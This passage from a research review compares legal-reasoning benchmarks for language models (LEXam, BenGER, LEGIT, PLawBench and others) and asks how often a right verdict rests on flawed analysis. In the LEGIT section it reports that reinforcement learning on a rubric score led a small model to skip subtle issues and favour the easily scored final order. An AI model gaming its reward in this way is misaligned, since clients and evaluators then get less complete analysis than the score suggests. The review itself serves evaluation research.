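A true but irrelevant statement can also count as a false premise. One question asks for the minimum amount in a diversity case, and the correct option is $75,000.01, because the amount must exceed $75,000. Part of Mistral's reasoning was that the Constitution sets no minimum. That is true, but the question was about the statute, so the student who graded the answer marked the premise as irrelevant. Mistral then chose $75,000, which was wrong. Had it chosen $75,000.01, that premise alone would have made its answer a "right conclusion from false premises".

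Counting irrelevant premises as false probably inflates the flawed share only slightly. About 96% of the answers that drew a conclusion from false premises, whether the conclusion was right or wrong, contained at least one misinterpretation, so irrelevance was rarely the only error. However, the evaluator labeled premises irrelevant much more often than the students did. It gave that label to about 9% of GPT-4-turbo's premises on the full set, while the students gave it to only 2 of the 148 premises in their set.

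The evaluator wrongly counts an answer as sound when it reaches the right conclusion from incomplete premises, because the answer contains no error to detect. Mishra and colleagues think this matters little, because the students found only one such case in 120 answers. But the lawyer who graded LegalBench found the inference missing from about a quarter of GPT-3.5's error-free explanations. The students may have found fewer cases because the request for numbered steps drew out more reasoning, or because they filled in gaps as they read.

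### Telling models about their errors

Mishra and colleagues also tried to use the taxonomy to improve the answers. They warned the model in the prompt that it often misinterprets, hallucinates and brings in irrelevant points, and explained each of these errors. They tested the warning on Gemini-1.5-Flash and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four styles of prompting: reasoning step by step, planning before solving the question, checking and revising the answer, and selecting a reasoning strategy first.

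Llama's accuracy rose under all four styles, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. Gemini's rose by 1.2 and 3.0 points under the first two styles and fell by 1.8 and 1.2 points under the other two. A gain of 4 points is seven questions out of 175, and it is smaller than the difference between the paper's two baseline scores for Llama. With plain step-by-step reasoning and no warning, Llama scores 53.7% in this experiment and 45.1% in the main results, possibly because the researchers used a newer version of the model.

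Mishra and colleagues report these gains in accuracy but don't report correctness for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the warning reduced the share of right answers that rest on a false premise. If a model got seven more verdicts right but reached all seven through false premises, that share would rise.

*LegalDrill* (2026) uses error feedback to train small models instead of putting it in the prompt. One model diagnoses the mistakes in a small model's answer and describes how to reproduce them in any legal setting. A stronger model then writes pairs of answers, one with the mistake and one without, and the small model trains on the pairs. In the published example, the mistake showed up as a wrong final yes or no. If the verdict were right but the analysis flawed, the diagnosing model would have to find the error from the reasoning alone.

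### Reasoning models

All five models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since released reasoning models, trained to work through many steps before answering. No published study appears to have applied this taxonomy to them, so there is no comparable figure for current models, though some newer studies cover parts of the question.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on Chinese and English legal tasks. Its error analysis lists outdated legal knowledge, limited ability to interpret the law, and factual hallucinations. The last two resemble the premise errors that Mishra and colleagues found in older models, but the list doesn't show how many of these errors occurred in answers that reached the right verdict.

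There is better evidence that reasoning models skip steps. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) scored answers by how many of the expected issue, rule, application and conclusion steps they contained. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got over 90% from a model grader but included less than 75% of the steps. An evaluator that only checks for errors, like the one Mishra and colleagues built, would miss these omissions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) tests models on predicting Korean judgments, and separately scores whether they cover each issue and whether they get it right.

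The most recent taxonomy, in *LEGO* (2026), instead examines wrong answers. It sorts about 430 errors by the earliest step that made the final answer unrecoverable. In 37% of cases the model chose the wrong legal provision, and in 21% it ignored a prerequisite, such as a condition that must hold before a provision applies. The taxonomy helps explain why verdicts fail, but its sample excludes right verdicts, however bad their reasons.

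Mishra and colleagues published their data and code, so running the evaluator on a current model would take little work. Human grading would take much longer. At 30 to 60 minutes per answer, a single grader would need roughly 90 to 175 hours to grade one model's answers to all 175 questions. Newer models may also already know the textbook. Mishra and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4o and Llama, because both sometimes gave the right letter but garbled the option's text.

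## What do law exams show that multiple-choice scores do not?

A right answer that rests on a false premise is less likely to earn full credit on a law school essay exam than on a multiple-choice test. The student reads a long story with several legal problems and must find each one, state the rule and apply it to the facts. Professors give points for each step, so a right conclusion alone earns little.

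Law exams show that models with nearly the same score for verdicts can write analyses of very different quality. Exam studies are less useful for estimating how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed analysis, because most report only an average score for whole answers. One study, on German law, gives counts that allow an estimate of about 4%, but that figure depends on a language model's grading and a narrow definition of a flaw.

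### How an essay earns points

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, publishes its complete marking scheme for exam essays. German legal analysis usually starts from a norm, or statutory rule. Its central step is subsumption, which means fitting the facts under the elements of the norm. American law schools call this step application. The scheme divides 100 points as follows.

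| What the grader looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Right result | 20 |
| Knowledge of the law: definitions, norms, disputed points | 15 |
| Subsumption | 15 |
| Finding the issues | 10 |
| Choosing the right legal basis and order of analysis | 10 |
| Depth on the main problems | 10 |
| Method: hypothesis, definition, subsumption, result | 10 |
| Organization, terminology and formalities | 10 |

An essay that states only the right result can earn at most 20 points, which converts to a 1 on the German scale of 0 to 18. Passing requires 50 points, or a grade of 4. The actual mark would probably be even lower, since graders may not give points for catchwords without a definition or subsumption.

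A student who gets the result wrong and everything else right could keep 80 points, which is a grade of 13. Grades of 10 to 12 already count as a distinction. Graders also cannot deduct points for the same mistake twice. If a student wrongly decides early on that a contract exists, the grader marks the later sections as though the contract existed.

The total score can still hide a badly misapplied rule. An essay that lost all 15 points for subsumption and nothing else would score 85, although in practice it would lose points for method too. To find essays that reach the right result through flawed analysis, you need each essay's separate scores for result and subsumption.

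### ChatGPT's first law exams

In an early test reported in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT four final exams from the University of Minnesota Law School. The exams covered constitutional law, employee benefits, taxation and torts (the law of injuries), with a total of 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions.

One of the four researchers produced the ChatGPT answers. The other three mixed them with their students' exams and graded them all without knowing which were which. (The tax exam was all multiple choice, so it needed no blind grading.) But according to Business Insider, at least two of the three graders correctly suspected which exams came from the AI because of the perfect grammar and repetition.

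ChatGPT averaged a C+, which would earn credit toward a degree but put a student on academic probation. It ranked 36th out of 40 in constitutional law and last or next to last in the other three courses.

ChatGPT did somewhat better on essays than on multiple choice, averaging the 17th percentile of the class on essays and the 7th on multiple choice. Weak arithmetic explains part of the difference. On the tax exam, ChatGPT got 8 of the 29 mathematical questions right, about what guessing would give, and 16 of the 31 other questions. The percentiles also rank ChatGPT against students, so the difference between them isn't comparable to the gap LegalBench measured between verdicts and analysis.

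On the constitutional law exam, ChatGPT answered 21 of the 25 multiple-choice questions correctly (84%), but on the issue-spotting essay question it clearly identified only one of five issues. A multiple-choice question normally states the issue, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would have noticed the issue by itself.

The graders thought ChatGPT stated rules well, even in technical subjects. For example, it explained well when the federal law on employee benefits overrides state law, including the statutory language and the relevant Supreme Court cases. It applied rules much less thoroughly. In torts, it correctly wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant's actions caused the injury, but never assessed whether the facts showed this. It also skipped an element of a rule on continued health coverage, missing that one employer was too small for the rule to apply.

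Choi and colleagues also tried asking the model for a chain of reasoning before each multiple-choice answer. The score fell from 51 to 44 out of 95, a difference that could be due to chance. So there was no sign in this test that explaining improves answers, although it had seemed to in the forerunner of LegalBench.

The grades and comments describe average quality. Choi and colleagues don't report how many essays reached an acceptable conclusion through faulty analysis, and many essay questions may have no single right conclusion to count.

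### From four options to thirty-two

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, built a much larger test from 340 exams that professors at the University of Zurich set in 116 courses between 2016 and 2023. The exams are in English or German and cover Swiss, European and international law. The version presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has 7,537 questions, of which 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple choice. (One table in it still lists 4,886, apparently the count from an earlier version.)

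The original exams contained only 398 multiple-choice questions and 363 true-or-false questions. Fan and colleagues broke these into single statements and recombined them. A typical question now gives two to five statements and asks which are correct, and each option is a combination, such as "i and iii".

The same 385 questions were given with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options, which varied the number of options without changing the law. Each question has five statements that can be true or false, making 2^5 = 32 combinations, so the longest version lists every possible answer. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each of seven models answered correctly, along with its average score on the open questions.

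| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options | Open questions (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 56.9 |
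| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 48.1 |

Every model did worse each time the list of answer options grew. The chance of guessing correctly also fell, from 25% to about 3%, but the larger effect is probably that a short list lets a model choose the right option while knowing only part of the law.

Suppose a model knows whether two of the five statements are true and has no idea about the other three. Of the 31 wrong combinations, 24 contradict what it knows. In the four-option version, the three wrong options are drawn at random from those 31, so the model can usually rule out most of them. If it guesses among the remaining options, it picks the right answer about 70% of the time. In the 32-option version, eight combinations fit what it knows, so it guesses correctly 12.5% of the time.

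That model would look competent on the four-option test, even though it lacked knowledge of more than half the law in each question. DeepSeek-V3's score fell nearly as steeply, from 59% to 16%.

If a model that gets a question right with 32 options would also get it right with four, we can use the table to calculate what share of its correct four-option answers become wrong with 32. That share is (68.6 − 35.6) / 68.6, or 48%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73% for DeepSeek-V3. These percentages don't measure how often the reasoning was flawed, because Fan and colleagues compared only the chosen options and didn't grade the reasoning. A longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and some correct answers among 32 options are lucky too. Still, many correct answers on an ordinary four-option test seem to need less legal knowledge than the questions appear to require.

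The 32-option results also agree better with the open-question results than the four-option results do. DeepSeek-V3 ranks third of the seven models with four options, but sixth on the open questions and last with 32 options. Each four-option score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its third place could be luck. The 385 questions come from only ten courses, so they don't cover the same law as the open questions.

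Fan and colleagues also found that, on the 16-option questions, all models did much worse when asked which statements were *incorrect* rather than correct. The effect was especially strong for reasoning models. Both kinds of question require the same knowledge, so some of the models' judgments about the statements must depend on how the question is worded.

### Grading the open questions

Each open question comes with a professor's reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rules to recall and apply. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote a grading prompt and revised it until they were satisfied with the scores. With this prompt, a language model compares each answer with the structure of the professor's answer and deducts points for mistakes such as invented or wrong citations.

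Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) grade every answer, and the lowest score counts. This protects against a grader that is too generous, particularly toward its own answers, a risk because all three graders were also among the models tested. GPT-4o was the most lenient of four graders that Fan and colleagues compared.

GPT-5 had the best average score, 70.2 out of 100, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged the lowest, 10.0. In a sample of answers, the researchers found flawed legal reasoning and references to wrong or fictitious authorities. They do not report how often these errors occurred in answers with the right conclusion.

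To check the panel, three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but two experts typically differed by about two points on the same answer. Weighted kappa, a stricter measure of agreement, was 0.49. Fan and colleagues call that substantial, but it is moderate on the usual scale.

The researchers then tested whether the panel could replace an expert. They left out one expert, averaged the scores of the other two, and checked whether the panel or the left-out expert was closer to that average. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert they left out, so it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

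That supports using the panel to rank models by average answer quality, but it doesn't show that the panel would detect one misapplied element in an answer with the right conclusion. The experts gave a single score for the whole answer, so two who both gave a 6 may have objected to different things.

LEXam therefore measures average quality, and its published scores are not enough to calculate what share of correct conclusions were reached through flawed rule application. A researcher could calculate that share from the existing materials by having graders mark the conclusion and each step of the model answer separately, then looking only at the answers with the right conclusion.

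### Right answers under German marking

Nagl and colleagues come closer to detecting flawed rule application because they score the result separately from the subsumption (applying the rule to the facts). They tested 12 models on 596 exam cases that call for a full essay, most of them from a German journal for law students, and on 531 short questions that call for a yes or no and a brief reason. GPT-5.4-mini graded all the answers using the reference solutions.

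The short questions have their own marking scheme, with 40 points for the result, 25 for knowledge of the law and its norms, 25 for subsumption and 10 for clarity. The table shows the scores this scheme allows in some extreme cases.

| Answer | Result (40) | Norms (25) | Subsumption (25) | Clarity (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound analysis | 40 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
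| Right verdict, right norm, misapplied to the facts | 40 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Right verdict, wrong norm, no valid subsumption | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong verdict, otherwise sound | 0 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 60 at most |

An answer needs 50 points to pass. The correct verdict earns 40 and clarity earns 10, so a clear answer with the correct verdict could pass even if it cited the wrong norm and all its reasons were wrong. GPT-3.5's answer about Sophia's $34,000 claim would score about 75, although it failed both of LegalBench's grades. It would get the same 50 points, plus perhaps half of the 50 for norms and subsumption, because it handled the amount correctly but reversed the diversity rule.

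In practice, passing the short questions was almost the same as getting the yes-or-no decision right. For each of the 12 models, the pass rate was within five percentage points of the share of correct decisions.

The models' scores differed far more on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for five of the 12 models on the 581 essay cases from the journal.

| Model | Right yes/no decisions, short questions | Average essay score | Essays that passed |
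|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 61.8 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 51.5 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 60.4 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78% | 44.2 | 25% |
| Llama 4 | 77% | 36.1 | 4% |

GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 score two points apart on yes-or-no decisions, but GPT-5.4 passed the essays 78% of the time and Llama 4 almost never did. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no scores would think the two models were about equally good at German law.

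The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the essays pose harder problems than the short questions. Random guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, which narrows the gaps between the models' scores. Llama 4 also wrote only about 700 words per essay, compared with roughly 2,600 for GPT-5.4, and a short essay has less room to earn points. The journal cases are public, so some models may have seen the solutions in training. But these factors probably don't explain all of the 74-point gap between two models with the same verdict score.

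### A flawed share of about 4%

For the short questions, Nagl and colleagues count answers whose verdict doesn't match their subsumption, the application of the rule to the facts. Of the models' 6,365 answers, 1,541 had the wrong verdict and 4,824 the right one. The subsumption was weak in 175 of the answers with the right verdict, or 3.6%, a share Nagl and colleagues don't calculate.

The share of correct decisions with weak subsumption (application of the rule to the facts) varies with the strength of the model. It was about 1% for the strongest commercial models and about 6% for the open-weight models, which anyone can download.

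These figures are far below the 40% that Mishra and colleagues' evaluator found for GPT-4o on civil procedure, and below the roughly 20% that seems more likely after correcting for false alarms. Better models explain some of the difference, but different definitions of a flawed answer probably explain more. Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as flawed if any step contained an error, while this count includes only weak subsumption, so it may miss a right decision that cites the wrong norm. The answers were also short, averaging about 50 to 170 words depending on the model, which leaves fewer places to make a mistake.

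The grader may also have been too lenient with answers that reached the right verdict because, like Mishra and colleagues' students, it knew the correct decision in advance. Nagl and colleagues report that scores for result and subsumption were closely correlated on every set of questions. This could be because good reasoning tends to produce right answers, or because the verdict influenced how the grader scored the reasoning.

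The flawed share also depends on the cut-off for "weak" subsumption, which Nagl and colleagues don't state. Their essay results suggest a strict one. They flagged 992 of 6,959 journal essays as long but shallow, meaning over 2,000 words with at most half marks for subsumption and depth. Yet they counted only 18 essays with a correct result and weak subsumption. Either nearly all the shallow essays also missed the right result, or an essay can get half marks for subsumption without counting as weak. In the second case, a looser cut-off would give a higher flawed share.

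The opposite mismatch was slightly more common. Of the short answers with the wrong decision, 222 (about 14%) had sound subsumption. Nagl and colleagues describe these as failures of consistency, in which the model's stated answer doesn't follow from its own reasoning.

The answer format may explain part of the mismatch between verdicts and reasoning. The prompt asked for a yes or no before the reasoning, so a model that doesn't think before it writes had to give its verdict before writing any analysis. If the analysis then pointed the other way, the verdict was already written. The same order could also produce right decisions with weak reasons, because the model has to justify a verdict it reached some other way. Asking the same questions with the reasoning first would show how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

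### How far to trust the German grades

Nagl and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's grades with those of human graders on 45 essays. Fifteen came from people working without AI, 15 from people using it and 15 from models. Three people graded each essay without knowing who or what had written it. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's score and the average human score was 0.76 for essays with a human author and 0.64 for essays by models.

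They also ran the test that Fan and colleagues used, with a small allowance in the model's favor because the model costs less than a human grader. GPT-5.4-mini matched three of the five human graders on the human essays but none on the model-written essays, which are the ones the leaderboard depends on. Both results are uncertain because there were so few essays per grader.

Human grades are noisy too. The highest and lowest of each essay's three scores differed by 24 points on average, which is more than the total points available for the right result. In an earlier German study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner exams, and the highest and lowest grades for each exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

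No human graded the short yes-or-no answers, so the 3.6% figure is unchecked. A lawyer could read the 175 flagged answers and a random sample of the other correct ones in a few days. That would show whether the grader flagged sound analyses and, more importantly, how many flawed ones it missed.

The people who wrote essays without AI (mostly law students, with two hours per case) averaged 50 points and passed about half the time. Those who could use AI averaged 66, about the same as the strongest models on their own. By German standards, the best models write competent exam essays, though they still lose about a third of the points.

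### What professors prefer

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked lawyers to compare answers instead of scoring them. Sixteen American professors who teach contracts from the same casebook wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Some are about what a case held or what a doctrine means. Others are about policy or how the law applies to a short set of facts.

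The professors wrote short answers to some of the questions. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM had access to the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. For each pair, they picked the answer they would rather give a student, and they could flag either as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning.

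The 16 professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and all of them preferred the AI answers overall, including those whose own answers did best. The preference was nearly as strong for questions that apply law to facts (74% for Gemini) as for recall of cases and code (77%). Salinas and colleagues later used another model as a judge to rank newer systems, and each of these also beat the professors on average.

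The result is good evidence that lawyers find these explanations useful, but weaker evidence that the explanations apply the rules correctly. Professors chose the better of two answers, and an answer with a small error can still be better than a vague one. They also tended to prefer longer answers, although length and style explained only part of the AI's advantage.

The harm flags are the study's closest measure of error. Professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues', with individual professors ranging from 1% to almost 40%. But a flag doesn't show whether the answer's conclusion was right, since an answer can also mislead a student by being incomplete or confusing. Some questions also have no settled answer, so a conclusion can't always be marked right or wrong. The study therefore measures preference and perceived harm, and the 3.5% can't be used as the share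 of correct conclusions reached through flawed rule application.

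## Do models that predict a court's decision also find the court's reasons?

In legal judgment prediction, a model reads the facts and claims of a real case and predicts the court's order. Researchers used to score only the order, but written judgments also give the court's reasons, so researchers can compare the model's analysis with the court's.

Two recent studies compare models' reasons with the court's, and a third scores models against points that lawyers drew up from real cases. Models often miss or misjudge issues that the court decided, but none of the three studies reports how often correct outcomes came with such errors. Missing an issue isn't always a mistake, since a court's reasons may not be the only good ones.

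### Turning a judgment into a tree

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* introduced a dataset called LEGIT in December 2025. It contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from South Korean district courts, 300 of them reserved for testing. The cases involve disputes such as unpaid loans, tax bills and revoked driver's licenses. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized the facts of each case and broke the court's reasoning into a tree of issues. The researchers then corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

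The root of the tree contains the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. Each issue below it contains a party's argument and the court's conclusion on that argument, and can split into narrower issues. The median case has seven issues.

The model under test sees only the facts and the claim. A model grader then goes through the tree and checks whether the answer raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion. With N issues below the root, the score out of 10 is:

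score = 5 × (1 if the order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 × (issues raised / N) + 3 × (issues raised and decided correctly / N)

### The rice cake case

In one case, a person with accident insurance was found dead with a rice cake in their mouth. The paramedic's notes listed signs of choking, but the post-mortem report left the cause of death undetermined. A former husband testified that the deceased drank often and had fainted after drinking. The beneficiaries sued the insurer for 54 million won and had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. An external cause could be choking but not an existing illness.

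| Issue | The beneficiaries' argument | The court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The insurer must pay 54 million won | Claim dismissed |
| 1 | The policy covers this death | The insurer owes nothing |
| 1.1 | The death was sudden and fortuitous | It was |
| 1.2 | The cause was choking, an external accident | The evidence does not establish choking |

GPT-4.1 raised all three issues below the root, found the choking unproven and dismissed the claim. OpenAI's o3 also raised all three, but wrote that the paramedic's notes made it "natural to assume" that the rice cake had blocked the airway. Because of this error about the cause of death, it decided issue 1 wrongly and wrongly ordered the insurer to pay. A small Korean model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never broke issue 1 into its conditions. It reasoned that an undetermined cause of death can generally count as an accident, and also ordered payment.

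By the formula, o3's answer earns 2 points for coverage and at most 1 for correctness. EXAONE's earns 0.67 in total.

Those two errors changed the order, but other errors might not. Suppose a model finds that the insured choked but that the death was neither sudden nor fortuitous, and dismisses the claim. It has both conditions backwards, yet it still scores 8 out of 10, with 5 for the order, 2 for coverage and 1 for issue 1.

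A model can easily reach a dismissal this way because the beneficiaries, like Sophia, had to prove every condition, so one mistaken finding against them is enough. An order to pay is harder to get right by accident because it requires a finding for them on every condition.

### Scores, lawyers and lenient graders

GPT-4.1 had the highest average score of the twelve models tested, 5.71 out of 10. The reasoning model o3 averaged 5.36, and the weakest model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, averaged 4.02. All twelve are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

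Gemini 2.0 Flash graded all these answers. To check graders like it, the researchers had seven Korean lawyers, in two separate groups, grade answers to 44 of the test cases, covering 300 issues. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, with 0.67 a common minimum. The two groups of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini graders and 0.20 for Gemma-3-4B.

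These alphas measure agreement on total scores, and half of each total depends only on the final order. Graders who agree about the order therefore agree about much of the score, even if they disagree about the reasons.

The model graders look worse when checked issue by issue. Of the 148 issues that one group of lawyers marked as missing from the answers, the other group agreed on 131, GPT-4.1-mini on only 63, and GPT-4.1 on 45. The researchers attribute this to the models accepting similar but legally different concepts as matches. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also too lenient, so the published scores probably overstate how many of the court's issues the tested models found. The lawyers were stricter even though they were told to apply a loose standard when deciding whether an answer had raised an issue.

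The graders agreed with each other more when they graded issue by issue. When the researchers instead gave them the full judgment and asked for one overall score from 0 to 10, agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro (alpha) fell from 0.82 to 0.26.

### Right conclusions above wrong ones

LEGIT's grader marks both the order and the issues in each answer, so its marks are enough to calculate a flawed share, but the researchers don't report one. Their closest figures are for single branches of the tree. The table shows how often a model decided an issue correctly, depending on how it handled the sub-issues below it.

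| Model | Every sub-issue it raised was right | At least one was wrong | It raised none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 26% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% | 29% | 49% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 88% | 21% | 46% |

An error on a sub-issue usually led to a wrong conclusion on the issue above it, as it did for o3. But GPT-4.1 still reached the right conclusion about a third of the time after such an error.

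If GPT-4.1 got at least one sub-issue wrong in 40 of 100 issues, got every sub-issue it raised right in 50, and raised none in the other 10, it would decide about 65 issues correctly at the rates in the table. About 14 of those 65, or 21%, would include at least one sub-issue that the model got wrong, and another 6 would have no sub-issues. The 21% only illustrates what the flawed share could be, because the 40, 50 and 10 are assumptions and a correct conclusion on one issue is not the same as a correct final order.

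The last column covers models that decide an issue without breaking it down. A milder version of this appears in a case about an insolvent company that agreed with its landlord to cancel their debts to each other. A builder the company had not paid asked the court to undo the deal as a fraudulent conveyance, meaning a deal by which a debtor unlawfully reduces what its other creditors can collect. The court examined three conditions: whether the builder's claim was older than the deal, whether the deal harmed other creditors, and whether the landlord had acted in good faith. EXAONE-3.5-32B correctly concluded that the deal was fraudulent but raised only one of the three. (It got the final order wrong on a different point.)

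Across the test cases, answers with better issue scores were also much more likely to get the court's order right. The researchers suggest that good reasoning causes correct orders. That may be so, but difficult cases would lower both scores and produce the same pattern.

### What a model learns from the score

The researchers also used the LEGIT score to train Gemma-3-4B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. A larger Gemma model graded the answers during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the final test.

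The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.81. Converted to percentages, the parts of the score changed as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right final orders | 36% | 52% |
| Issues raised | 60% | 54% |
| Issues raised and decided correctly | 33% | 38% |

The trained model raises fewer issues but is right about more of those it raises. The points it loses on coverage and gains on correctness almost cancel out, so nearly all of the improvement in its score comes from the final order.

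The score rewards coverage only slightly, which may explain why coverage fell. In a case with seven issues, raising one and getting it wrong earns 0.29 points, while getting the order right earns 5. If raising a doubtful issue lowers the chance of the right order by more than about six percentage points, leaving it out gives a higher expected score. The researchers similarly suggest that the model learns to stick to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones that might upset higher-level conclusions, though a client might well need to hear about the subtle ones.

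By contrast, giving the untrained model the statutes and precedents that the court had cited improved all three parts of the score and increased the share of issues raised to about 73%.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* also tested outcome-only training, which rewards the final order and ignores the reasons. The model trained this way scored only 4.31 and even got fewer orders right than the model trained on the full score. This is weak evidence against the worry that rewarding reasons must reduce accuracy, since each method had a single training run on one small model.

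### Free speech at the European Court of Human Rights

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They chose 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that European states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. All 30 concern Article 10, on freedom of expression. The Court decides such cases in four steps:

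1. Did the state interfere with someone's expression?
2. Did the law provide for the interference?
3. Did the interference pursue a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, which mostly means proportionate?

GPT-5.4 received the Court's account of the facts and national law, plus a list of the precedents the Court cited. Of its three prompts, one gave no guidance on how to reason, one included an expert's description of the steps, and one had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

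Three senior law students then compared the model's analyses of 22 cases with the Court's own. They rated how comprehensive each step was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing, and also rated how concise each analysis was.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Official guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

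The Court found a violation in 77% of these cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 was with two of the prompts. With the prompt that gave no guidance, GPT-5.4 got one more case right than that program would have. These accuracy figures are no evidence that GPT-5.4 can tell a justified restriction from an unjustified one.

Answers with higher-rated analyses were hardly more likely to reach the right decision. Across the 60 rated answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a right decision was 0.08. Answers with the right decision had an average rating of 4.27, and those with the wrong one 4.20. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for reasoning quality.

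That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and the students' exact scores agreed barely better than chance (an alpha of 0.09), though they were usually within a point of each other. Noisy ratings push any correlation towards zero. Only about one decision in five was wrong, which leaves few wrong answers to compare with the correct ones. Model judges could not easily replace the students. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with each other more than the students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

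Raina and colleagues also call the model's analyses shallow. This is hard to reconcile with average ratings around 4, but their own reading of the answers supports the criticism better. They found that the model drew vague conclusions where the Court was firm, relied on national rulings that a higher court had overturned, and treated proportionality superficially. They don't count how many answers with the right decision had these faults.

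### Scoring the reasoning apart from the conclusion

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese law with 850 questions, 750 of which ask for an analysis of a case. None asks the model to predict what a court did. Lawyers and law PhD candidates wrote the questions from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases, and gave each one its own rubric. The rubrics for case analyses give separate points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes, with the most weight on reasoning.

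In one example, a couple divorce on paper so that they can keep a public rental home and qualify to buy another. They still live together and later dispute lottery winnings. A model correctly concludes that each owns half and that an earlier payment of 250,000 yuan doesn't reduce either share.

| Part | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| Facts | 10 | 20 |
| Reasoning | 24 | 30 |
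| Statutes | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 80 |

A grader without the rubric gave the same answer 76.5 out of 80. Shi and colleagues present it as an answer that looks accurate but has flawed reasoning. The scoring suggests milder flaws, since 25 of the 31 lost points were for facts and statutes, and the published comments on those deductions mostly describe omissions. For example, the model left out why the couple divorced and didn't cite the article on dividing joint property.

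The conclusion is worth an eighth of the points in this rubric, compared with a fifth of an essay's points in BenGER and half of the LEGIT score. An answer with the right outcome but bad reasons would therefore score much lower under this rubric than under LEGIT's.

All 24 models in the main results scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. The table shows the percentage of available points that four of them earned.

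| Model | Conclusion | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.0 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9 | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.8 | 34.5 | 15.8 |

The gap between conclusion and reasoning is about 20 points for GPT-4o and 4 to 10 points for the others. As with LegalBench, these averages aren't enough to calculate a flawed share. Part of the gap may come from the marking rules. Some questions give credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the right logical order, so a model can lose points for sound steps in an unexpected order. A Gemini model graded the answers, after a pilot study in which its scores on case analyses correlated at 0.81 with those of legal experts.

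### When the court's reasons are not the only good ones

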